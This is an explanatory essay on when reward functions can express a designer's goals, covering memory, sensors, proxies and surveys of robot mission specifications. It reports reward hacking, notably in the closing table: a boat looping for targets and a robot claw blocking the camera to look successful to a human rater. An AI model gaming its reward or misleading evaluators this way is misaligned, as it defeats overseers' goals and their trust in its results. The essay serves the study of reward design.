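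Now suppose the robot can also take a different route that always brings three parcels to each building. A robot that tracks deliveries should ignore this route, because 4 is more than 3. But if the tracking system exists only in the training depot, the robot should take it, because 3 is more than 2. A model that predicts rewards can't supply the missing information, because after the first delivery it predicts the average, two parcels for each building. The robot never saw that total in training, and the total doesn't show which building needs parcels. Vamplew and Foale conclude that if the rewards won't be available after deployment, the designer should train the robot on the model's predictions from the beginning.

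How serious this is depends on what the robot has to remember. A robot can easily store its last action or count its jobs. In games and simulators, the rewards remain available. The problem is serious for physical tasks such as folding clothes or handling liquids, where researchers compute the reward using thermal cameras or motion-capture sensors that they would prefer not to install in every home.

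### Learning the memory from people's scores

Designers often train a reward model on people's judgments instead of writing a reward function. Most of these models assume that a person scores each step separately and adds up the results. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. Their models read a trajectory step by step and update a hidden state, a short list of numbers that serves as memory. The reward at each step depends on the state, the action and this memory. The models have to learn both the rewards and what to remember from only a total score for each trajectory.

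Early and colleagues tested the models on five tasks. In four of them, an agent moves around a flat area with a treasure zone, and the state contains only the agent's position. In Timer, the agent loses a point for each step in the treasure zone during the first 50 steps and gains a point for each one after that. In Moving, the zone slides back and forth. In Key, the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has picked up a key, and in Charger it is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. The fifth task is a version of Lunar Lander, a standard simulation, in which the craft must stay on the pad for 50 steps and then take off and hover.

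The table compares their most reliable model with an otherwise standard reward model without memory. It gives the mean squared error in predicting the total score of new trajectories, so lower is better.

| Task | Model without memory | Model with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.3 | 0.5 |

A clock would be enough for Timer and Moving, because only the time matters there. Key and Charger depend on what the agent has done.

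The utility-difference recipe can go wrong in practice when u is learned. One of the other models predicts a total score after each step and uses the change in that prediction as the reward. It predicted the totals of complete trajectories well, but on Timer its error for individual rewards was 101.8, compared with 0.2 for the model without memory. Early and colleagues suspect that this is because the model is trained only on scores for complete trajectories, not on individual rewards or scores for partial trajectories. The rewards still add up to the predicted total, but they are a poor guide for an agent that learns from them step by step. On Lunar Lander, agents that used this model's rewards almost never learned to hover, while agents that used the most reliable model did so consistently.

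Early and colleagues also trained agents on the true rewards, with and without the hidden information. Agents that saw only their position did poorly even with the true rewards. The learned models supply agents with both rewards and a memory, and agents that used the most reliable model came close to those with full information. They outperformed the fully informed agents on Timer and Lunar Lander, perhaps because the learned memory was easier to use.

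These results come from favorable conditions. A program produced the scores instead of a person, and Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers because they knew two were enough for these tasks. Still, the models tolerated errors fairly well. On all but one measure, the model with memory stayed more accurate than the model without memory was with clean labels until at least 30% of the labels were swapped.

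When the scores come from real people, the hidden state may also capture things unrelated to the task. Early and colleagues say that it may represent something in the environment that the person noticed and the state omits, but it may also represent the person's mood or quirks of memory. People tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end, for example, and a model with memory can learn that habit as easily as it learns that a key opens a treasure chest. The model then predicts the scores more accurately but doesn't necessarily get closer to what the person wants.

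### Goals that no memory can express

No history-based reward can express the prize example, in which Alice wants to maximise the smaller of Ann's and Ben's chances of winning. There are only two possible histories, one where Ann wins and one where Ben wins. Whatever total reward each gets, a coin toss has an expected reward equal to their average, so it can't rank above both, which is what Alice wants. Adding memory to the state doesn't help, because Alice doesn't rank policies by the average value of their outcomes.

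Memory does help if Alice cares about what actually happens. Suppose there is a prize every week, and she would be happy as long as Ann and Ben end up with about the same number. She can give each list of winners a utility equal to the smaller of their two prize counts, and the recipe turns this into a reward of 1 point whenever the person who is behind wins. The program only has to remember who is ahead and by how much.

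Vamplew and Foale describe this as a choice about when to apply the utility function. Alice can apply it to the results of each run and then average, or average first and then apply it. If she applies it to each run, a history-based reward can always express her goal, and for the robot with two buildings the only history needed is the totals. If she applies it to the averages, memory may not be enough, as in the prize example. "Be fair to both buildings" could mean either, so a designer has to decide which she means before she can tell whether memory will solve her problem.

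A penalty on variance is also a judgment about the whole distribution of results. In Bowling and colleagues' example, the agent gets 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1, and Alice's score is the average total minus three times the variance. If the agent remembers its first reward, Alice can reward it for choosing the opposite, which fixes the best policy. But no history-based reward reproduces her full ranking:

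| After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 1 | Average total | Variance | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 1 | Choose 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose 1 | Choose 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Choose 1 | Toss a coin | 1.25 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The third policy is an even mixture of the first two, so its value is halfway between theirs under any history-based reward, but Alice ranks it below both.

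If Alice only needs the best policy, she can get it in general and not just in this example. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and no other reference point gives a smaller average. So Alice's score for a policy is the highest value, over all numbers m, of the expected utility

u(T) = T − 3(T − m)²

where T is the total. For any fixed m, this is an ordinary utility of the total, which a history-based reward can express. Alice can try several values of m, find the best policy for each, and keep whichever scores highest. In the example, m = 1 leads to the policy that always ends up with a total of 1, while m = 1.5 leads to the one that always chooses 1. The right m depends on the environment, so she has to repeat the search if the environment changes.

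For goals whose best policy is random, the state can include a coin toss. Suppose someone tosses a coin every morning and shows the result to Alice's solar-powered robot. She gives it 1 point for doing the long round on heads or sitting in the sun on tails. The only optimal policy now delivers 1.5 parcels a day on average and uses no more power than it generates, which no reward could single out before. The same method works for the prize, although anyone who can arrange it could let the coin pick the winner. The reward still doesn't match Alice's ranking, since a robot that sits in the sun on heads and does the long round on tails meets her goal equally well but gets no points. She also has to know the right odds beforehand.

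### When the designer knows more than the robot

Memory can store only what the robot has observed. If the robot can't hear requests, the reward has to come from someone who can. Bowling and colleagues cover this case by defining goals as preferences over what the designer observes. If those preferences satisfy the five conditions, the designer can compute rewards from her own observations, apply the discounts, and send the results to the agent, which just adds them up. The agent still receives one number per step, as in the standard setup, even if the discounts depend on things that only the designer observes.

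The office manager from the first section is a designer of this kind. Her rewards put every policy the robot can follow in the same order the office would, so no misspecification remains and the only obstacle is the robot's lack of information.

How much trouble this causes depends on whether the robot's actions affect the hidden fact. Donnelly and colleagues describe an earlier system in which the reward depended on a monitor's internal state that the agent couldn't see, so the same action in the same state seemed to earn different rewards at random. If the hidden fact is a matter of chance, as with coffee requests, the agent can treat the rewards as noisy. If people ask for coffee on half of the mornings, the manager's rewards have the same effect on the robot as a fixed reward of 0.5 for every cup.

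Hidden facts that result from the robot's own actions cause more trouble. Suppose a corridor has three squares, with a treasure on the left, the start in the middle and a key on the right. Reaching the treasure ends the run and earns the robot 1 point if it has the key and nothing otherwise. The robot's policy depends only on its position, even though the reward also depends on the key.

With memory, the robot goes right, comes back and goes left. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 0.81. Without memory, it has to behave the same way every time it is in the middle. If it always goes left, it arrives without the key, and if it always goes right, it never reaches the treasure. Its best option is to choose at random. If it goes right with probability p, the value is

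0.81 p(1 − p) / (1 − 0.81p)

The highest possible value is about 0.39, at p ≈ 0.70. So with a correct reward, the robot earns less than half of what it could earn with one bit of memory.

Standard learning algorithms may not even find that policy. Q-learning stores a single number for going left from the middle, but the move is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the average it learns depends on what the robot has been doing. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) introduces Committed Q-learning and proves that it converges to the best policy that depends only on the current observation, under an assumption about the environment called rewire-robustness.

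Letting the coffee robot hear requests doesn't help either if its reward is the same for every cup. It has no incentive to act on the requests, so it still always fetches coffee or never does.

### Features that are hard to measure

A designer can often put the missing fact in the state by adding a sensor, even an imperfect one. Suppose the robot gets a microphone that picks up 90% of requests but registers a request on 10% of the mornings when nobody asks. If people ask on half of mornings, a robot that fetches coffee whenever the microphone registers a request earns 0.19 on average under the manager's rewards. That is close to the 0.23 it would earn with perfect hearing, and about twice the 0.09 it would earn by always fetching coffee.

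If the microphone also determines the reward, it becomes a proxy. The robot then scores 0.23, although the coffee it brings is still worth 0.19 to the office. If the robot can set off the microphone by playing a recording, it can earn points for coffee nobody wants.

Modal tasks need a state feature that no sensor can detect in the current moment. In the workshop example, the robot earns 1 point for each step of work and loses 2 for each step where it can't get back to the hall. If the state contains a bit that is 1 wherever the robot can still return, the same reward function works whether or not the door locks. With γ = 0.9, once the robot is inside, working in the workshop forever is worth 10 if the door stays open and −10 if it locks.

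If moves never go wrong, the designer can compute that bit by marking the hall, then marking every room from which one move leads to a marked room, and repeating until no more rooms can be marked. This requires a map of the building that shows which doors lock. The reward function is now the same for every building, but the bit isn't, so Alice has moved the work of describing each building from the reward to the state.

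A robot could also learn the bit by trial and error. Skalse and Abate sketch a learning method for a wide class of modal tasks. But the simplest way for a robot to discover that a door locks is to get locked in, which Alice wanted to avoid. A simulator helps if its doors behave like the real ones.

For other goals there is nothing to add to the state, because nobody records the fact that matters. Someone may ask for coffee and then change their mind without mentioning it. The second version of Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't help, because it covers only preferences over what the designer observes. If a cleaning robot sweeps dust under a rug that Alice never lifts, she observes the same thing as if it had thrown the dust away, so a reward based on her observations must treat the two as equal, even though she wouldn't if she knew.

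### Which repair works for which goal

In the table, "best policy only" means that the repair can make the best policy optimal but doesn't reproduce the designer's full ranking.

| Kind of goal | Does memory fix it? | Does an added feature fix it? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the robot's earlier actions | Yes | Not needed | |
| Depends on earlier events the robot can't observe | No | Yes, with a sensor | |
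| Utility of the total reward | Yes, by storing the total | Not needed | |
| Objectives with different discounts | Yes, with one number per objective | Not needed | |
| Penalty on variance | Best policy only | No | An algorithm that estimates the variance of the total |
| Worst-case balancing within each run | Yes, by storing each objective's total | Not needed | |
| Worst-case balancing of averages | No | Best policy only, with a coin toss in the state | An algorithm that adjusts the weights as the policy changes |
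| Constraints on averages | No | Best policy only, with a coin toss; fully, if what matters is a shared supply whose level the state can include | An algorithm for constrained problems |
| Strict priorities | No | No | Several rewards, compared in order |
| Modal tasks | No | Yes, if someone can compute what the robot could do | An algorithm that learns what the robot could do |
| Preferences about states never reached | No | Yes, if the environment includes an event that leads there | |
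| Facts nobody observes | No | Only once someone can measure them | |
| Incomparable values | No | No | A person who makes the choice |

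## How often are realistic goals inexpressible?

Some goals need extra memory and others need a different learning algorithm. No one seems to have directly measured how common either kind is by taking a sample of real goals and testing whether a reward can express each one. This is hard partly because the answer depends on how much of the goal the reward has to match, what the state contains, and which goals we count.

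The flower bed example shows how much the standard matters. The robot has only four deterministic policies, so we can check every task of a given type.

| What Alice specifies | Possible tasks | Tasks a reward can express |
|---|---|---|
| One policy that must be the best | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| A set of acceptable policies, range standard | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| A set of acceptable policies, equal standard | 15 | 9 (60%) |
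| A ranking of all four policies, without ties | 24 | 8 (33%) |

Rankings are expressible least often because V(12) + V(21) always equals V(11) + V(22). If policy 11 is the best, policy 22 has to be the worst, so Alice can choose only the order of the other two.

Whether a reward can express a task also depends on what the state includes. The feed trial is one of the failures in the table, but a reward can express it if the state includes the last feed. The percentages also treat every task as equally likely, although a gardener is probably more likely to want one particular feed on each bed than to run a trial.

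### Random tasks

Abel and colleagues measured how often a reward function can express a random task. For each point on their graphs, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used their linear program to check whether a reward function could express each set, by both the equal and the range standard. The environment had four states, three actions and random transition probabilities, except when they varied one of these. They also varied the discount, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed from each other.

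Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting. Reward functions could express clearly more tasks by the range standard than by the equal standard. The share of expressible tasks fell when tasks had more acceptable policies, and it fell most strikingly when those policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks aren't limited to contrived examples, but they warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they used.

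We can calculate the share exactly for sets of two policies. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies. A reward can express a pair only if the two policies differ in a single state, and each policy has eight such neighbors among the 80 others. So a reward can express 10% of pairs. With S states and A actions, the share is

S(A − 1) / (Aˢ − 1)

| States | Actions | Deterministic policies | Share of pairs a reward can express |
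|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 27% |
| 4 | 3 | 81 | 10% |
| 4 | 5 | 625 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 3 | 729 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 0.03% |

These figures assume that every policy eventually visits every state. They are the same for any discount above zero and for both standards.

The results under the two standards differ for larger sets. With four states and three actions, a reward can express 2.4% of sets of three policies under the range standard but only 0.13% under the equal standard. The range standard allows one policy to be the best and the other two to be slightly worse variations on it. The equal standard requires the set to contain every combination of the permitted actions, and three policies can do that only if they take different actions in one state and the same actions in every other state.

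Counting sets of every size, only 2,401 of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ meet the equal standard, so the result depends heavily on how big the random sets are. In their appendix, Abel and colleagues give a default size of two, but they also describe drawing the size at random between one and the number of policies. If they did the latter with 81 policies, nearly every task would be inexpressible.

### Why random sets are a poor sample of goals

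The policies that a person finds acceptable usually share a feature that makes them acceptable. Suppose Alice wants a robot to get to a desk by any route. Thousands of policies might do this. A random set of that size would almost certainly be inexpressible, but Alice can express this one by giving 1 point for arriving. Any deterministic policy that gets there is worth more than 0 and any that doesn't is worth 0, so the reward meets the range standard.

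People also tend to accept small variations on a good policy, and a reward can more often express a set of similar policies. Suppose there are four states, and the second acceptable policy has a 20% chance of differing from the first in each. A reward can then express the set 82% of the time. If the chance is two-thirds, as it would be for two unrelated policies with three actions, the figure falls to 11%. But acceptable policies sometimes differ widely. A country can have everyone drive on the left or everyone drive on the right, and those two policies differ on every road.

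Random sampling also does not reflect that designers often choose the state with the task in mind. A designer who wants a robot to deliver coffee will probably let the robot detect whether it is holding a cup.

These considerations suggest that random tasks are harder to express than real ones, but the experiment also leaves out some of the hardest goals. Every task in it is a set of deterministic policies in a known environment, so none involves limiting average power use, tossing a fair coin, or ensuring that a robot can return to the start in any building.

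### What "almost no tasks" means

Skalse and Abate write that Markov rewards can express "almost no" tasks in the three classes they study. This is a statement about all possible tasks in a class, so it doesn't mean that Markov rewards will almost always fail to express the goals of designers with several objectives.

For several objectives, Skalse and Abate count as a task any rule that ranks policies by their expected rewards. The rule need not be sensible, and may even prefer a policy that is worse on every objective. A single reward function can express only the rules equivalent to a weighted sum, which are a tiny part of the whole. This doesn't establish how often realistic goals are inexpressible, because the goals people actually have may mostly be among the expressible ones. Skalse and Abate offer constraints, strict priorities and their other examples as illustrations, and say that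 these aren't necessarily the most important objectives.

Their result for risk similarly rules out all but affine transformations of the return. A company that makes thousands of small deliveries may care only about the average, in which case it doesn't need to transform the return.

A reward function can express every modal task if it has to work in only one known environment, but almost none if it has to work in all environments.

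An inexpressible task can also be very close to an expressible one. Suppose a robot delivers up to three parcels a day to two buildings, and Alice slightly prefers an even split. She scores a policy by raising each building's average daily deliveries to the power 0.99, adding the results, and raising the sum to the power 1/0.99. This isn't a weighted sum, so no reward reproduces her ranking. The best score is 3.02, for an even split. If she instead rewards the robot with 1 point per parcel, it might take all three to the same building every day, which scores 3 on her measure. Using the wrong reward therefore lowers her score by at most 0.7%.

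### Tasks with an order

Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) write in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* that non-Markovian tasks are arguably "more the norm" than Markovian ones. They don't count such tasks, but they give examples: operators have to shut down a nuclear power plant in a specific sequence in an emergency, and legal procedures require people to submit documents in a particular order.

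Whether these examples need a history-based reward depends on what the state includes. If it includes the position of every valve, Alice can penalise closing valve B while valve A is open. If it includes a list of the documents already submitted, she can penalise submitting the third before the second. In both cases the state records the earlier steps, so a Markov reward is enough.

If the state does not record the earlier steps that the reward depends on, adding memory solves the problem. In one of Rens and colleagues' test environments, an agent earns 10 for finding a treasure map, 70 for then hiring a guide, 95 for collecting the treasure and 180 for selling it. It earns nothing for collecting the treasure without a guide or equipment. Their agent learns a finite memory that tracks these steps, much as Gaon and Brafman's does. Even if Rens and colleagues are right that such tasks are the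 norm, adding memory can handle the tasks they describe.

### Games that people invent

Asking people for goals is one way to get a better sample. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated the descriptions into short programs by hand, which gave them 98 games.

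The programs combine conditions that must hold at one moment or for a while, and specify their order. For example, to throw a ball into a bin, the player must hold the ball, then the ball must move without anyone holding it, and then it must be in the bin. If the state contains only the positions of objects, a reward can't distinguish a throw from placing the ball in the bin by hand. If it also records whether the ball is flying freely, the designer can give a point when a flying ball lands in the bin. But some players also specified where to throw from, so the reward has to depend on where the player stood earlier, unless the state records that position.

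Davidson and colleagues count the building blocks of the programs, not the games that need this kind of memory. Each building block pairs a condition with when it must hold. There are 126 different ones, half of which occur only once, and the five most common account for 47.5% of all occurrences. We can't use these figures to estimate how often a game needs memory, because some building blocks that refer to time, such as "at some point, the ball is in the bin", can be checked at a single moment.

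Their results do suggest that a finite memory is enough for most of the games. They wrote an interpreter that turns each program into a machine with a finite number of memory states and uses it to score recordings of people playing. The interpreter covers the vast majority of the elements in the programs. The memory may still need to be large, though. Davidson and colleagues mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket's car park. If it had 100 spaces, he would need one bit per space to remember which he had used, which gives about 10³⁰ possible memory states.

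However, the study's design guaranteed much of this result. Participants had to provide a scoring system, and Davidson and colleagues excluded games that were unclear or took too much interpretation to translate into programs. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a program for a goal like "I want to do well in school". Because each program scores a recording of what the player did, it can't measure what the player could have done or an average over many games.

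### Robot missions

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, collected 245 mission requirements from 306 robotics papers and used them to develop a catalog of 22 patterns, such as visiting rooms in a fixed order. They group the patterns by subject, but we can also sort them by what the reward would need to depend on, assuming the state includes the robot's location, its current action and any relevant conditions, such as whether there is an obstacle.

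| Type of pattern | Number of patterns | What the reward needs |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoid a place, or react to an event immediately or at the next step | 5 | The current transition |
| Do something before or after an event, with any delay | 4 | One bit of memory |
| Visit or patrol several places, perhaps in order or equally often | 10 | A record of earlier visits |
| Visit a place at least, at most or exactly n times | 3 | A counter |

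17 of the 22 patterns generally need memory. The coffee robot's task combines two of these, since the robot has to bring coffee some time after a request and must not bring any before one. The robot doesn't need memory in some buildings, such as one where the only way to the office is through the kitchen, because it can't visit the office before the kitchen.

The catalog lists each pattern once, however common it is, so we can't conclude that 17 out of 22 missions need memory. Menghi and colleagues also looked only for requirements about movement, and dropped keywords that referred only to actions, such as "balance". Balancing is the kind of task a Markov reward handles easily.

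Their second dataset gives some idea of frequency. They analysed 1,216 formal specifications from robot applications, written with a programming tool called Spectra, and 35 from earlier research. The table groups their counts by whether the rule might need memory.

| Type of specification | Robot applications (1,216) | Earlier research (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance or reactions that can be checked within one step | 76% | 0% |
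| Statements about the starting state | 10% | 0% |
| Visiting, patrolling or waiting | 6% | 91% |
| Other, including rules too complex to match a pattern | 8% | 9% |

The engineers wrote 155 of the Spectra specifications using references to the past. Menghi and colleagues found that 129 of these don't need memory, because they match patterns that refer only to the present and the next step. For example, "if the alarm was on a moment ago, the robot must now be moving" means the same as "if the alarm is on, the robot must be moving a moment later". A reward that depends on the current transition can express this.

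So at most about 14% of the specifications from robot applications need memory, compared with about 90% of those from earlier research. One reason for the difference may be that a Spectra specification is usually one small rule. The 1,216 rules come from 11 applications, or about 110 each, and an application needs memory if any of its rules does. If each rule independently had a 6% chance of needing memory, 99.9% of applications would have at least one such rule. This isn't an estimate, because real rules aren't independent, but it shows that a small share of rules can make most applications need memory.

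An engineer may also have added the memory already, for example as a variable for whether an order is waiting.

Menghi and colleagues also worked with two robotics companies, Bosch and PAL Robotics, to define five realistic missions, all of which include visiting or patrolling. In one, a robot fetches coffee in a university building, which they describe as visiting places in a strict order. But if the state includes what the robot is carrying, a cup of coffee already shows that it has visited the machine.

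It is often unclear whether a mission requires tasks to be done in a particular order. Menghi and colleagues give the example "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office", which might or might not mean the kitchen first. Two of them independently read 436 requirements written in ordinary language. They found 66 that their patterns couldn't express and 102 that were ambiguous. Of the remaining 268, they chose the same patterns for only 112. A count of missions that need memory would therefore depend on who read them.

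We can learn very little from these data about constraints on averages or modal tasks, because of the languages the engineers used. All but 22 of the 1,251 specifications are in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. As Skalse and Abate point out, this language can describe only what actually happens, so it can't express "you should always be able to return to the start". The other 22 originally referred to probabilities, but Menghi and colleagues replaced these with a requirement that the condition hold on every possible path. A requirement to succeed with at least 95% probability is a constraint that no reward can express, even with added memory, whereas the goal of succeeding as often as possible needs only an ordinary reward and perhaps some memory. After the replacement, we can't tell which of these the engineers wanted.

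The partial counts suggest that goals that depend on order or earlier events are common in robotics, so a designer with a mission of several steps should expect to need some record of progress in the state. We have no comparable figures for goals that no reward function can express even with such a record.

### When people give the rewards

Designers sometimes have people reward an agent directly instead of writing a reward function. The rewards may then depend on the past even if the goal doesn't. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as an agent learns, but the trainers might just get tired.

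MacGlashan and colleagues had programmed the dog's behavior in advance, so it didn't learn anything. In the first two episodes it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on which group the trainer was in. In the last episode it behaved acceptably for everyone. Trainers who had seen it behave badly tended to respond positively to its first step, and the others tended to respond negatively. A Markov reward has to give the same number for all three groups, so it can't reproduce the trainers' feedback.

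This experiment doesn't show how often goals are inexpressible. It involved one simple task, and nothing suggests that the trainers disagreed about what the dog should do. A designer who knew what they wanted the dog to do could have written a reward for it. The difficulty arises when an algorithm treats people's feedback as a measure of how good an action is, although the feedback also reflects what they have come to expect.

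Adding memory would help a model predict this feedback, but an agent that maximises the predictions might still behave badly. *The syntax and semantics of goals* gives the example of a marathon runner who rewards herself for running faster than the day before. If she isn't also averse to getting slower, her best strategy is to repeatedly slow down and improve again. If she gets 1 point for every minute she takes off her time, she can slow down by ten minutes and then earn 10 points by returning to her old pace, while a runner who stays at her best pace earns nothing.

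If she also loses a point for every minute she gets slower, her reward is a change in utility, as in the general recipe for history-based rewards, and she no longer gains by slowing down. The trainers' reactions partly fit this pattern, since they tended to criticise the dog for getting worse as well as praise it for improving. But they also tended to criticise behavior that had been acceptable all along, which a reward based only on improvement would not penalise.

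## How does this differ from careless reward design?

The marathon runner can repair her reward, but no reward that depends only on the robot's position and load can express the office's task of bringing coffee only on request. In both cases a reward that seemed reasonable leads to behavior that nobody wanted, so the behavior alone doesn't show whether a better reward exists.

### Four reasons a reward can be wrong

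Suppose Alice's delivery robot misbehaves and she traces the problem to its reward. There are four possible explanations:

- **Carelessness.** She could have written a better reward over the same state, using only what she already knew.
- **Cost.** The right reward exists, but it is too complex to write out or too expensive to measure.
- **Gaps in experience.** The right reward exists, but she wrote hers, or a program learned it, with only some situations in mind, and the robot has met others.
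- **Inexpressibility.** No reward over the state matches what she wants.

Careless reward design often involves bad arithmetic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) attributes many failures to people misjudging how small rewards add up. Suppose Alice gives a robot 1 point for delivering a parcel and, to keep it near the desks, 0.02 points for each step it spends beside one. She could have calculated before training that, with γ = 0.99, a robot that parks beside a desk forever earns 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 points, twice the value of a delivery.

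In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy treat everything the designer conveys about her wishes as a message, and ask how many bits it must contain before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise the resulting proxy.

The agent picks the outcome that the proxy ranks highest among those it can reach, and the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes are reachable. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome belongs at random to one of L groups, and the agent can reach the outcomes in only one group. The proxy therefore needs a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and Alice wants the agent to reach a safe one at least half the time. By their formula, she must supply at least 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits for a million groups. If she conveys her wishes by answering yes-or-no questions,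 she must answer at least 2.3 million of them, because each answer carries at most one bit.

The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is far from how people explain what they want. Marklund and his coauthors also prove a version in which all outcomes in a known cluster have the same value, and argue that specifying the reward would still take a prohibitive amount of information. That argument assumes the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a cluster or none of them. If a cluster is as broad as "the power stays on", a capable agent can probably always reach some outcome in it, and the amount of information needed falls sharply.

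A proxy built from very few bits can provably still be useful if something limits how hard the agent optimises it. In practice, designers limit this by stopping training early or penalising the agent for straying from a base policy.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is about gaps in experience. Suppose Alice writes a reward for a robot in a courtyard with paving and gravel. The robot loses 1 point per step on paving, 2 per step on gravel and nothing on any other surface. In winter, ice forms, and the robot takes every icy shortcut because it loses no points on ice.

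Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment she wrote it for. Alice's reward produced good behavior in a courtyard without ice, and would have done so whatever she thought about ice, so it is no evidence that ice is harmless. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to penalties of 0, 2 and 4 points per icy step. Crossing four steps of ice then loses 8 points on average, while a detour over ten steps of paving loses 10, so a planner that minimizes the average loss still crosses the ice. A risk-averse planner that minimizes the worst-case loss compares 16 with 10 and takes the detour. In their experiments, combining this kind of inference with risk-averse planning helped to reduce side effects.

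A designer can also look for gaps in a reward before the robot encounters them. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and a program combines them into one. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program chooses which environment the designer should examine next. In tests with a simulated designer, this led to better rewards than picking environments at random or by how difficult they looked. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward caused a self-driving car to crash.

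None of this helps the coffee robot. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the method in *Inverse Reward Design* allows the true reward to come from a wider set than the set the designer chooses from. The program could therefore include the possibility that only requested cups have value, but it would still have no way to detect a request.

### What more work on the reward achieves

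If the reward is misspecified because getting it right takes too much effort or because of a gap in experience, more information from Alice brings it closer to what she wants. We can calculate what happens when no reward function can express the task.

Suppose a program fits a reward to Alice's judgments about the two flower beds. The program uses the standard model, in which the probability that she prefers one policy to another is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first policy's return minus the second's. She compares each acceptable policy (12 and 21) with each unacceptable one (11 and 22) equally often, and always prefers the acceptable one.

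Because V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22), any reward that puts 12 ahead of 11 by d also puts 21 behind 22 by d. The other two comparisons are tied together in the same way. So every reward gets at most two of the four comparisons right. The program's penalty for each pair of linked comparisons is

log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + log(1 + eᵈ)

This is 2.25 when d = 2, 1.63 when d = 1, and reaches its minimum of 1.39 when d = 0. The best-fitting reward therefore gives all four policies the same return and predicts each of Alice's answers with 50% confidence. If she answers another million questions, the result will be the same.

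More work can find a less harmful proxy, such as the reward for copying policy 12, but it can't produce a reward that agrees with all of her judgments.

### A diagnosis in order

Suppose Alice has seen the robot do one thing when she wanted another. She can look for the reason in this order:

1. Calculate the return of both behaviors under the current reward. If the one she wanted earns more, the reward ranks them correctly and the training is at fault.
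2. List the comparisons she is sure of, and use the linear program to check whether any reward over the state agrees with all of them. If none does, check again with rewards that can depend on the whole history. If one of those works, **change the state** by adding memory. If her judgment depends on something the robot doesn't observe, the state needs a sensor. If neither would be enough, **change the objective and the algorithm**.
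3. If some reward does agree, ask whether the failure happened in a kind of situation that she or the training data had left out. If so, **gather data** there.
4. Otherwise, ask whether she can write and measure the right reward at a reasonable cost. If so, **edit the reward**. If not, she can pay for better measurements, learn the reward from more judgments, or limit how hard the robot optimises.

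It is tempting to start by editing, because an edit can always fix a single failure. If two policies have different visitation frequencies, Alice can set the reward for each state and action to the frequency under the policy she wants minus the frequency under the other. The difference in value is then

Σ [ρ_wanted(s, a) − ρ_other(s, a)]²

which is always positive. An inexpressible task therefore shows up as a series of successful edits, each of which brings back an earlier problem. But a complicated reward and an unfamiliar environment can also keep a designer busy with one edit after another.

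Alice can tell the two apart by looking for a weighted mixture of the preferred behaviors that has exactly the same visitation frequencies as the rejected ones mixed with the same weights. By a standard theorem about linear inequalities, such a mixture exists if no reward agrees with a finite list of strict preferences. In the flower bed example, the mixture is even on each side. Once Alice has found such a mixture, she can stop looking for a better reward. If she only has estimates from recorded runs, the two sides will match only approximately, so she needs enough runs to rule out a small difference.

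The same comparisons can help check a particular reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how well a person's preferences over trajectory distributions agree with those the reward implies. A low score shows that the reward is wrong, but not whether another would do better. The score may also be misleading if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

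### The boat race and other documented cases

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. In these five, an agent earned a high reward without doing what its designers wanted:

| Task | What earned reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race (CoastRunners) | Hitting targets along the course | Circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared |
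| Battles in StarCraft II | Damaging enemies' health or shields | Let the shields recharge, then damaged them again |
| Grasping with a robot claw | Looking successful to a person watching a video | Held the claw between the camera and the object |
| Exploring in Pokémon Red | Reaching screens unlike any seen before | Stayed near animated flowers and water |
| Finding a character called the Oracle in NetHack | Standing next to the Oracle's symbol | Ate a mold that makes monsters look like other characters, until one looked like the Oracle |

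The boat scored about 20% more than human players on average, although it kept crashing and catching fire. The designers' goal was easy to express. They could have given 1 point for finishing first, provided the state showed when each boat crossed the line. Instead they followed the convention of rewarding the game's own score, so the reward was careless by the definition above. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same score would probably have worked on a course without a lagoon, so a gap in experience also contributed.

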